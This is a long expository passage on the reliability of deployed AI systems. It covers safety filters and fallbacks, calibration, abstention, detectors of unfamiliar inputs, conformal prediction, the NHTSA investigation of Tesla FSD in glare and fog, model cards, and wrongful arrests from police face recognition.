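A filter is most reliable when its rule depends on things it can measure well, such as an amount of money, a speed or the number of failed calls. The cap on bank transfers works whether or not the model recognises the caller's voice. For a system like ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few measurements, engineers can prove that a simple rule always holds.

The rule against early passing in Go was a good filter for the same reason. A similar rule against losing to the cyclic attack would require judging which groups of stones are safe, which is what KataGo gets wrong. Each move on the way to the loss is also legal and looks ordinary by itself. Waymo's construction-zone entries present the same problem, since a rule against driving in closed lanes helps only if the car detects the closure.

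Opponents can also learn to stay just inside a filter's limits. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set AI agents that attacked a humanoid robot's software against agents that defended it. The defenders added checks for implausible sensor readings and movements. Later attackers kept their false readings below the thresholds, so the errors built up slowly without setting off an alarm. The robot reached its goal in every run without an attacker, but in only 25 of the 120 runs with both sides active.

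### When stopping is dangerous

After a filter blocks an action, the system still has to do something. If p is the chance that the intended action is wrong, h the harm it would then cause, and s the harm done by the fallback, the fallback is the better choice when

ph > s.

If a fraudulent payment would cost the bank £2,000, and holding a payment for a quick check costs £1 in staff time and annoyance, holding it is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2,000. A scan reader can fall back on leaving the scan in the ordinary queue, which costs even less, provided that a radiologist reads that queue soon.

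Stopping a car is usually safe on a quiet street, but in a fast lane it may cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The risk grows with the number of decisions. If a filter wrongly steps in once per 1,000 decisions, a car that makes ten decisions a second will stop needlessly about every 100 seconds. Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before it acts, but it then reacts more slowly to real hazards, as Uber's car did with its one-second delay.

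A fallback can also be the wrong action when the system has misunderstood the situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and began the standard fallback of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer here, though pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions.

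A fallback action that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when many cars take it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some first asked remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Testing one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this problem.

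An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. A vandal who knows that a delivery robot stops for anything unusual can trap it with a cardboard box, although a thief gains little by making a bank's automated system transfer a call to a person.

For these reasons, a moving machine usually needs several fallbacks, and they work best when used early. A car that slows down when spray first obscures its camera can still leave at the next exit, whereas one that waits until the camera is fully blocked may have to stop in its lane. Some machines have no passive safe state. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors, so both need part of the control system to keep working after the rest has failed.

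## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Much of the argument that these systems can be used safely depends on their ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong. A car that should slow down when spray starts to obscure its camera has to detect the spray, and a system that reads medical scans and passes doubtful ones to a radiologist has to identify which are doubtful. This ability tends to weaken in unfamiliar conditions, where people need it most.

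### Confidence and how it decays

Most classifiers already produce a possible warning signal, the probability they attach to their answer. *Calibration* is agreement between that stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

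ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 95% but only 85% of them are right, while the other half have 60% confidence and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 5 points.

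A model can be well calibrated without being useful. At a clinic where one patient in a hundred has a clot, a model that gives every scan a 1% chance of showing a clot is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which patients have one.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that a simple method called *temperature scaling* mostly corrected this. The developer divides all of a network's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit held-out labelled data. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 98%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On one network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes,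 temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

A weakness of temperature scaling is that T comes from familiar data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared temperature scaling with several more elaborate methods on images, text and records of clicks on advertisements. For the images, it used the kinds of computer-made damage found in ImageNet-C, at increasing severity. As the damage got worse, accuracy fell, as expected, but the models' confidence did not fall far enough to match, so calibration got worse too. Temperature scaling did very well on undamaged data but much less well under shift, so good calibration on the ordinary test was a poor guide to calibration on damaged images.

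The best method overall was an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones, and this disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. About five copies gave most of the benefit, with roughly five times the computation of a single network. Even ensembles became less well calibrated as damage to the inputs increased.

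Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that recent image models, especially those without convolutions, were better calibrated than the networks Guo's group had studied and lost less of that calibration when the inputs differed from the training data. A buyer should still measure calibration on data from the place of use, but should not assume that every modern model is wildly overconfident.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network whose neurons compute max(0, z) is made of linear pieces. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for almost any direction, moving an input far enough from the training data brings it into a final piece, where the gap between the top two scores keeps growing with distance and confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can go infinitely far, but the result shows that such a network's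 confidence does not automatically fall as inputs become less familiar.

### Declining to decide

*Abstention* means declining to decide a case and either passing it to a person or taking a safe default action. A system that can abstain decides only when its confidence is above some threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it decides. Raising the threshold normally lowers both the coverage and the error rate among the decided cases.

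The following invented figures are for a system that sorts 1,000 scans, before and after the hospital changes its scanner. In this simplified example, the change makes more of the answers wrong but does not alter the confidence scores.

| Confidence needed to decide | Scans decided | Errors before (rate) | Errors after (rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 106 (10.6%) | 190 (19.0%) |
| 0.60 | 920 | 66 (7.2%) | 146 (15.9%) |
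| 0.80 | 800 | 30 (3.8%) | 98 (12.3%) |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 48 (8.0%) |

Before the change, a hospital that has people read 400 of every 1,000 scans gets a 1% error rate on the rest. Afterwards, the model's total errors less than double, but its errors on the scans it decides alone rise eightfold. The staff who read the other 400 would see nothing unusual in their workload, because the system hands over as many scans as before.

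The right threshold depends on the same comparison as for any fallback, but uses the model's estimated chance of error in place of the true one. In the earlier payment example, holding a payment is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2,000. If the model estimates that chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 500, the bank releases the payment, saving the £1 cost of a check but losing £4 on average to fraud. Thresholds this far from 50% require very accurate probabilities, and rare events provide few cases for checking them.

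Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and can even lower accuracy for some groups. This happens when the model is confident in its mistakes about a group, because raising the confidence threshold then removes correct, lower-confidence answers and keeps the errors.

A better approach may be to learn from past cases whether the person or the model was more often right at each level of confidence. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on past mammograms from British breast screening. Compared with the usual two readers, their method produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the test used stored records, it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the system was sending them only the difficult scans.

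### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier divides its confidence among the answers it was trained to give, but an image may show none of them. One trained only on cats and dogs must split its probability between the two even when the picture shows a bus. Engineers therefore add a separate detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those above a threshold.

The simplest detector uses the classifier's maximum confidence and rejects inputs for which it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and it has been surprisingly hard to beat by much. Other methods look at the network's *features*, the list of numbers with which its last internal layer describes an image. The Mahalanobis method finds the average features of each class and measures how far the new image lies from the nearest average. If h is the new image's features, μ_c is the average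 for class c and Σ describes how the features normally vary together, the squared distance is

d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Dividing by the normal variation means that a small departure in a feature that rarely varies counts for more than a large one in a feature that varies a lot. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training images instead of to the averages. A third approach, activation shaping, deletes most of the weaker features, rescales the rest and recomputes the class scores. This tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly.

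OpenOOD is a public benchmark that compares such methods under the same conditions. The figures below come from its 2023 version, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one. "Near" images show objects that are outside ImageNet's classes but easy to mistake for them, and "far" images include textures and wild plants.

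| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 76% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 74% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71% | 90% |
| Activation shaping | 78% | 96% |

A refinement called SCALE later raised the best of these scores to about 81% on near images and 97% on far ones. The far scores look good enough for some uses, but the near scores do not, since even the best detector would rank a familiar picture as stranger than an unfamiliar one about one time in five. No method was best on every dataset, and the Mahalanobis distance, which had looked excellent on small images, was close to chance on the near images here.

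OpenOOD also includes a harder test in which blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's own objects count as familiar. The detectors did much worse on it because many responded to the change in style. This matters for a driving system because people will switch off a detector that raises the alarm at every wet road, but a detector that ignores all weather may miss fog that hides a lorry.

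Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors, because a model may read a strange scan correctly and misread an ordinary one. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods by how well they caught a classifier's mistakes of any cause, and simply using the classifier's confidence in its top answer worked best overall. The currently fashionable detectors of unfamiliar inputs may therefore not suit a hospital that mostly wants to know which answers to check.

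None of this protects much against an attacker. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial images and evaded all of them by including the detector in the attack's calculations.

### A proof that no detector covers everything

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Zhen Fang et al., 2022) sets limits on what even a much better detector, perhaps only a few years away, could do. It shows that, in general, no learning method trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every kind of novelty, however many examples it has.

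One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones, which makes it impossible to guarantee good detection from familiar examples alone. Suppose that 10% of familiar images fall in some region of the feature space and that false alarms and missed novelties are equally bad. If 5% of unfamiliar images fall in the same region, the detector should accept everything there, because rejecting would wrongly flag 10% of familiar images while accepting would miss only 5% of unfamiliar ones. If 60% of unfamiliar images fall there, it should reject everything in the region. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they are the same in both cases. Any method will therefore make the same choice in both and be wrong in one.

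Fang and colleagues' impossibility result holds even without the overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model has limited capacity, in the sense used in learning theory.

They also found that learning is possible under some conditions, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, no input is both familiar and unfamiliar, and the model is flexible enough to represent almost any division between the two. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for ImageNet-sized pictures it has more than 300,000 digits, so this result is of little practical help. A more useful assumption limits which familiar and unfamiliar distributions can occur. A factory camera that sees only bottles and the occasional foreign object comes much closer to meeting this assumption than a car that may encounter anything.

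Detectors can still be useful, but the result means that a claim to detect "unknown inputs" is incomplete without a list of the kinds of novelty the developer tested or assumed. For a car, that list belongs in its operating conditions.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to almost any model without looking inside it. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the idea from the late 1990s. Instead of one answer, the method gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The common "split" version suits the bank's voice interface well. With a target error of 10%, it works like this:

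1. The bank sets aside 99 calls with known correct menu items, none of them used in training.
2. For each call, it takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct item and computes the score s = 1 − p. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little chance.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new call, it keeps every menu item whose own score, 1 − p, is no higher than q.

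With n calibration cases and a target error of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. For 99 cases and a target error of 0.1, that is position 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose q is 0.85, so the bank keeps every item with a probability of at least 0.15. If a caller's words yield probabilities of 0.70 for "freeze card", 0.20 for "read balance", and less than 0.10 for each of the other items, the set contains the first two. The interface can then ask the caller which one they want. If the set contains only one item, the interface can act on it.

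The guarantee is

P(correct item is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes that the new call and the 99 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 calls is equally likely. The new call's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct item whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise it.) A poor model gets the same guarantee but needs longer lists to achieve it, and a list of the whole menu gives no information about which item is correct.

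The 90% is an average over possible draws of the 99 calibration calls, and the true figure for a particular draw is commonly about three points higher or lower. With 999 calls, this difference shrinks to about one point. The 90% is also an average over callers, so the miss rate can be much higher for some groups. For example, if the set misses the right item 46% of the time for the tenth of callers who have a particular accent, and 6% of the time for the rest, the overall miss rate is still 10%.

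A bigger problem for a system that acts alone is that the guarantee does not apply separately to the cases in which it acts. Suppose that, of 1,000 calls, 800 produce a single item, which is wrong in 95 cases, and 200 produce longer lists, five of which lack the right answer. The overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but 11.9% of the bank's unassisted actions are wrong.

### When the cases are not exchangeable

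Exchangeability fails whenever live cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, which is to say under distribution shift. If a new phone network distorts speech so that only 70% of correct items now score at or below 0.85, the sets will contain the right answer 70% of the time. They may look no different from before. In general, coverage can fall to

1 − α − d,

where d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event. The formula is reassuring if d is small, but measuring d requires labelled cases from the new conditions.

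Statisticians have devised several repairs, but each needs something that may be scarce. For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 to weight each calibration case by Q(x)/P(x), which is how common such inputs are in use relative to the calibration data. Someone has to know or estimate these weights, and weighting can greatly shrink the effective sample. If only nine of the 99 calibration cases come from night-time and the system will now run only at night, the effective sample is nine, and the threshold is the largest of those nine scores. With only eight such cases, no finite threshold gives 90% coverage, so the method has to return every possible answer. The method doesn't help with conditions missing from the calibration data or with concept shift.

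When error rates differ between known groups, a simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. This requires enough labelled cases from every group, including the rare ones. Conformal methods cannot give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions.

Gibbs and Candès took a different route in 2021 with a method that adjusts the target as errors come in:

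α_next = α_now + γ(α − err),

where err is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.009, which makes the next sets longer, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes. This holds over the long run for any sequence of cases at all, even one chosen by an opponent.

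The guarantee requires the system to find out soon after each decision whether it was right. A bank's system often will, because callers complain, but one that reads scans may wait months. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. With these settings, the rate after 1,000 decisions is guaranteed only to be within about nine percentage points of the target, and all the errors could occur in one foggy hour.

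Engineers can raise the threshold to allow for the worst shift in the inputs within a stated limit. This makes the prediction sets larger even when the inputs haven't shifted, and the guarantee doesn't cover shifts beyond the limit. A self-driving car has a more basic problem, because it has to choose one direction to steer and can't respond with a list of possible roads.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

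The largest public test of whether a system can detect when its own perception is failing is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* says it is intended for "a fully attentive driver". FSD relies only on cameras, and a *degradation detection system* is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and alert the driver.

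NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) records that each car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on, and that one struck and killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA finished this stage, the investigation covered nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

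NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's answers, the agency found further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet a second, so an alert one second before impact leaves almost no room to brake.

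Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and its analysis implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway.

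The count of nine crashes among millions of cars is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) noted numerous Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The summaries also don't give the number of miles that FSD drove in glare or fog, which is needed to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

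The regulator then opened an engineering analysis, which, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, is required before it can seek a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six incidents for study. It extends the concern about the original detector to the updated one.

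### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Teslarati also quotes him as arguing that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages, published by the trade site's editor, in which Musk wrote that cameras alone would be safer than cameras and radar together. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it has been widely available for years.

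The argument has some force, because the software has to choose which sensor to act on when two disagree. Ordinary car radar may not distinguish a stopped car from a bridge overhead, and braking for a bridge is dangerous too. Extra sensors are also not enough by themselves. One of Zoox's robotaxis drove into heavy smoke even though it had lidar and radar.

But the argument is mostly about how well the car perceives the road, while the investigation is mostly about whether it can tell when it perceives the road badly. A second kind of sensor clearly helps with the latter, because a radar echo that matches nothing in the picture is itself a warning. A detector that uses only the cameras has to detect the problem from the same pictures that the glare has spoiled. A completely white picture is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to detect low sun that hides one car and leaves the rest of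 the scene looking normal. The comparison with human eyes works against Tesla here, because dazzled drivers usually know they are dazzled.

### What the regulator asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that Tesla had earlier submitted an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents are not public, and the title might be ironic or describe one narrow case.

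Several of the plainer requests would reveal more. The agency asks for the detector's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, its threshold, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise, which any honest claim about a novelty detector should include.

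Another request concerns Tesla's changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections. Drivers complain about false braking every day, but a failure to detect fog may go unnoticed until somebody crashes.

The agency's letter deals equally with what drivers were told. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks what studies supported this. The agency also lists 15 public claims and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One Tesla post stated that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post whose video said that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

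In 2025 Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, pointed out that Tesla's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention, and asked Tesla to reconcile this with its public statements. Tesla's website also has a footnote that FSD needs active supervision. The drivers in the nine crashes may have had no useful warning. According to the July letter, they may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to step in.

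Outsiders can't check how good the detector is. In its first response to the agency, Tesla asked it to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", including its analysis of how effective FSD is (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own cars, which would be a good use of information about when a safety warning fails.

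Most of Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false braking to 23 September, because Tesla needed more time to compile its documents on whether those changes had worked. The public record contains no recall or closure since then, so the investigation appears to be still open.

Tesla has meanwhile released a new version to early users. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers but gives no baseline. Even a well-documented drop of that size would not settle the question about glare and fog, because a driver who gets no warning may not intervene.

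## Whether people are told the limits and act on them

A warning has to arrive in time to help, and the main complaint about Tesla's alerts in glare and fog is that they don't reach drivers in time. But a system can't alert people to most of its limits while it is running, such as where its developer tested it and how often it failed there. Buyers and users have to learn those from a document and then act on them.

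Police face recognition is a good test of whether people are told a system's limits and act on them. The software has become very accurate, its results often come with explicit warnings, and lawsuits have documented what officers did after receiving them.

### Model cards, labels and the law

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document published with a model that lists its intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, and its error rates for different groups and conditions. Their sample card described a model that detects smiles in photographs. The results by age and sex showed that the model wrongly labeled older men as smiling much more often than any other group.

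Many developers publish model cards but leave parts of them blank. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Most cards described how the model was trained, but fewer than a fifth had anything in the limitations section, and the same was true of the evaluation section.

American labelling for medical devices must state what a device is for, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it clears. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public information on 903 AI devices and found that only 56% had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. An earlier audit by Wu and colleagues, published in 2021, found that 93 of 130 devices had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. Manufacturers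 may have given the regulator more evidence than the public files contain, but hospitals can't use unpublished results in their planning. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that manufacturers include a model card in the label.

The European Union legally requires such statements for "high-risk" systems, which include police face searches. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy buyers can expect, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples.

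The AI Act's high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as police face searches, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that would spell out the duties. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had already identified legal shortcomings in Article 15. From the current text, a vendor would struggle to tell what error rate is "appropriate" for a face search, or whether it must publish a separate rate for each group.

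### What a useful statement contains

The following table is an invented example for a police face-search tool with a fixed threshold and a gallery of one million people. "Missed" is the share of searches for someone in the gallery that fail to return that person. "Wrong person" is the share of searches for someone not in the gallery that return somebody.

| Photograph searched | Missed | Wrong person, overall | Wrong person, worst group | What to do |
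|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, good light | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | A trained examiner compares the faces; seek separate evidence |
| Frontal, from a security camera | 9% | 0.4% | 2.5% | Two examiners compare the faces independently; seek separate evidence |
| Turned more than 45 degrees | 41% | 0.6% | 3.0% | As above, and do not treat an empty result as clearing anyone |
| Masked, edited or filmed off a screen; anyone under 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Do not search |

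Real documents omit the last row more often than any other. An officer with a photograph of a masked man learns from that row that the 0.3% figure doesn't apply to this search and that there is no other figure to use.

A statement like this should also include the number of searches behind each figure, because a group with no false matches in 100 test searches could still have an actual false-match rate of 3%.

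### One comparison or a million

Unlocking a phone by face is *verification*, in which the software compares the face with one stored picture, much as a bank checks a caller's voice. A detective with a still from a shop camera needs a *search*, which compares the still with everyone in a gallery of mugshots or driving-licence photographs. According to NIST's Patrick Grother, quoted by Security Magazine, a failure to recognise someone in verification is usually just a nuisance, because the person can try again, but a false match in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

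Searching is also much harder. Let m be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold. If the person in the still isn't in a gallery of N photographs, and the comparisons are independent, then

expected false matches = N × m, and P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ.

At a threshold where the false match rate, m, is one in a million, a stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. If the police search a gallery of a million photographs at the same threshold, they get one false match per search on average, and have a 63% chance of getting at least one. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would need a stricter threshold, with m about a hundred times lower, and would miss more of the people they are looking for.

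The rate m also differs between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In the example, m is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men, and women never match men. A search for a woman who isn't enrolled then has about an 18% chance of wrongly returning someone else. For a man the chance is 0.8%, even though the gallery holds four times as many men.

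Now suppose police run 1,000 searches for women suspects, half of whom are in the gallery, and the software finds 99% of those. That gives 495 correct results and about 90 wrong ones, so 15% of the women it names are the wrong person. For 1,000 men the figures are 495 and 4, or under 1%. An officer who has mostly searched for men would have every reason to think that the software is almost never wrong. (Not every program behaves this way. Some don't compare the photograph with each gallery entry in turn, and NIST notes that some keep false alarms steady as the gallery grows.)

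Police have traditionally searched without a similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, with the most similar first. The culprit will usually be among them if he is in the gallery, but if he isn't, the software still returns a full list of people innocent of the crime, and the list may look normal. Police can't tell from the scores whether the list includes him, because each developer uses its own scale and a score is not the probability of a match.

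### What NIST's tests show

The best face recognition programs hardly ever miss a match on good photographs. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15% in a gallery search for a leading program from the Japanese company NEC. Programs well outside the top group are also accurate. In March 2026, Biometric Update described one that ranked 112th of more than 350 at matching border photographs. In verification, it missed 1.08% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. By August, the gap between the leading vendors had narrowed further, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026).

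Differences between groups have lasted longer, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) still reported them in September. NIST's gallery test uses border photographs of about 350,000 people from four world regions. It sets each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. At that threshold, one program's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40% of searches. Part of the gap arose because the gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European ones, but the rate per comparison was still roughly 60 times higher. Another program's rate for every group was at most three times its rate for eastern European women.

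NIST chose those examples to explain its tables, so they don't describe the typical program. But they show that a police force could greatly reduce this kind of error by choosing a different supplier. NIST also advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches.

Poor photographs mainly cause misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, when a program confuses two people because it was trained on too few faces like theirs, as advocates of broad training data would predict.

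Critics have objected that NIST's pictures are too good to represent police work. NIST attributed the low error rates in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) mostly to excellent mugshots of cooperative people. It replies that serious false match rates occur even with good pictures, and that blur may raise or lower them depending on the program. This answers the claim that the tests hide false matches, but detectives still have no error rate for a grainy still from a ceiling camera. Screening out bad pictures automatically only partly solves the problem, because a low image-quality score does not always predict a failed match (*Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, Singal, 2026).

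### "An investigative lead only"

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 is the best-documented case. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the state police searched for a match to a dim still from its security video. According to Williams's lawyers, a photograph from his expired driving licence ranked ninth on the list of candidates. The detectives received a report stating in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

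The detectives then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked him, and police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

The officers could say they had followed up the lead, but the line-up wasn't independent evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the video with six photographs was likely to choose him too.

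More recent cases follow the same course, though much of what is known about them comes from complaints not yet tested in court. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that department policy treated face recognition matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case against the detective, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

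A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, and her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as probable cause without supporting evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Payne (2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*) describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville, Florida, whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court order separating him from his daughter. McConvey (2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*) blames Jacksonville officers for treating candidate matches as probable cause.

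Lyden and Peddie (2026), in *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, cover a Fort Myers man who is suing after a similar mistake. Local reporters had earlier described a "93% match" in what appears to be the same case. A reader would naturally take that to mean a 7% chance of error, a reading NIST warns against.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That number is small compared with the number of searches, but it is a minimum, because many defendants never learn that police used face recognition. The practice behind these arrests, relying on a match without independent evidence, seems to be common. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records had arrested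 people this way.

### The defence of leads

Police reply that a lead only has to be worth checking, even if it turns out to be wrong. This is reasonable, since tips from the public are often wrong too, and a search that narrows a million possible suspects to eight, one of whom is usually the culprit, can save weeks of work. If detectives then check phone records, alibis and height, a false match wastes some police time but does little other harm.

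There is evidence that the searches help. New York's police commissioner wrote in 2019 that detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime fell more where police had adopted face recognition. Cities that adopt it may differ from the rest in other ways, and the arrest count includes any mistaken arrests, so neither result measures how often the software found the right person.

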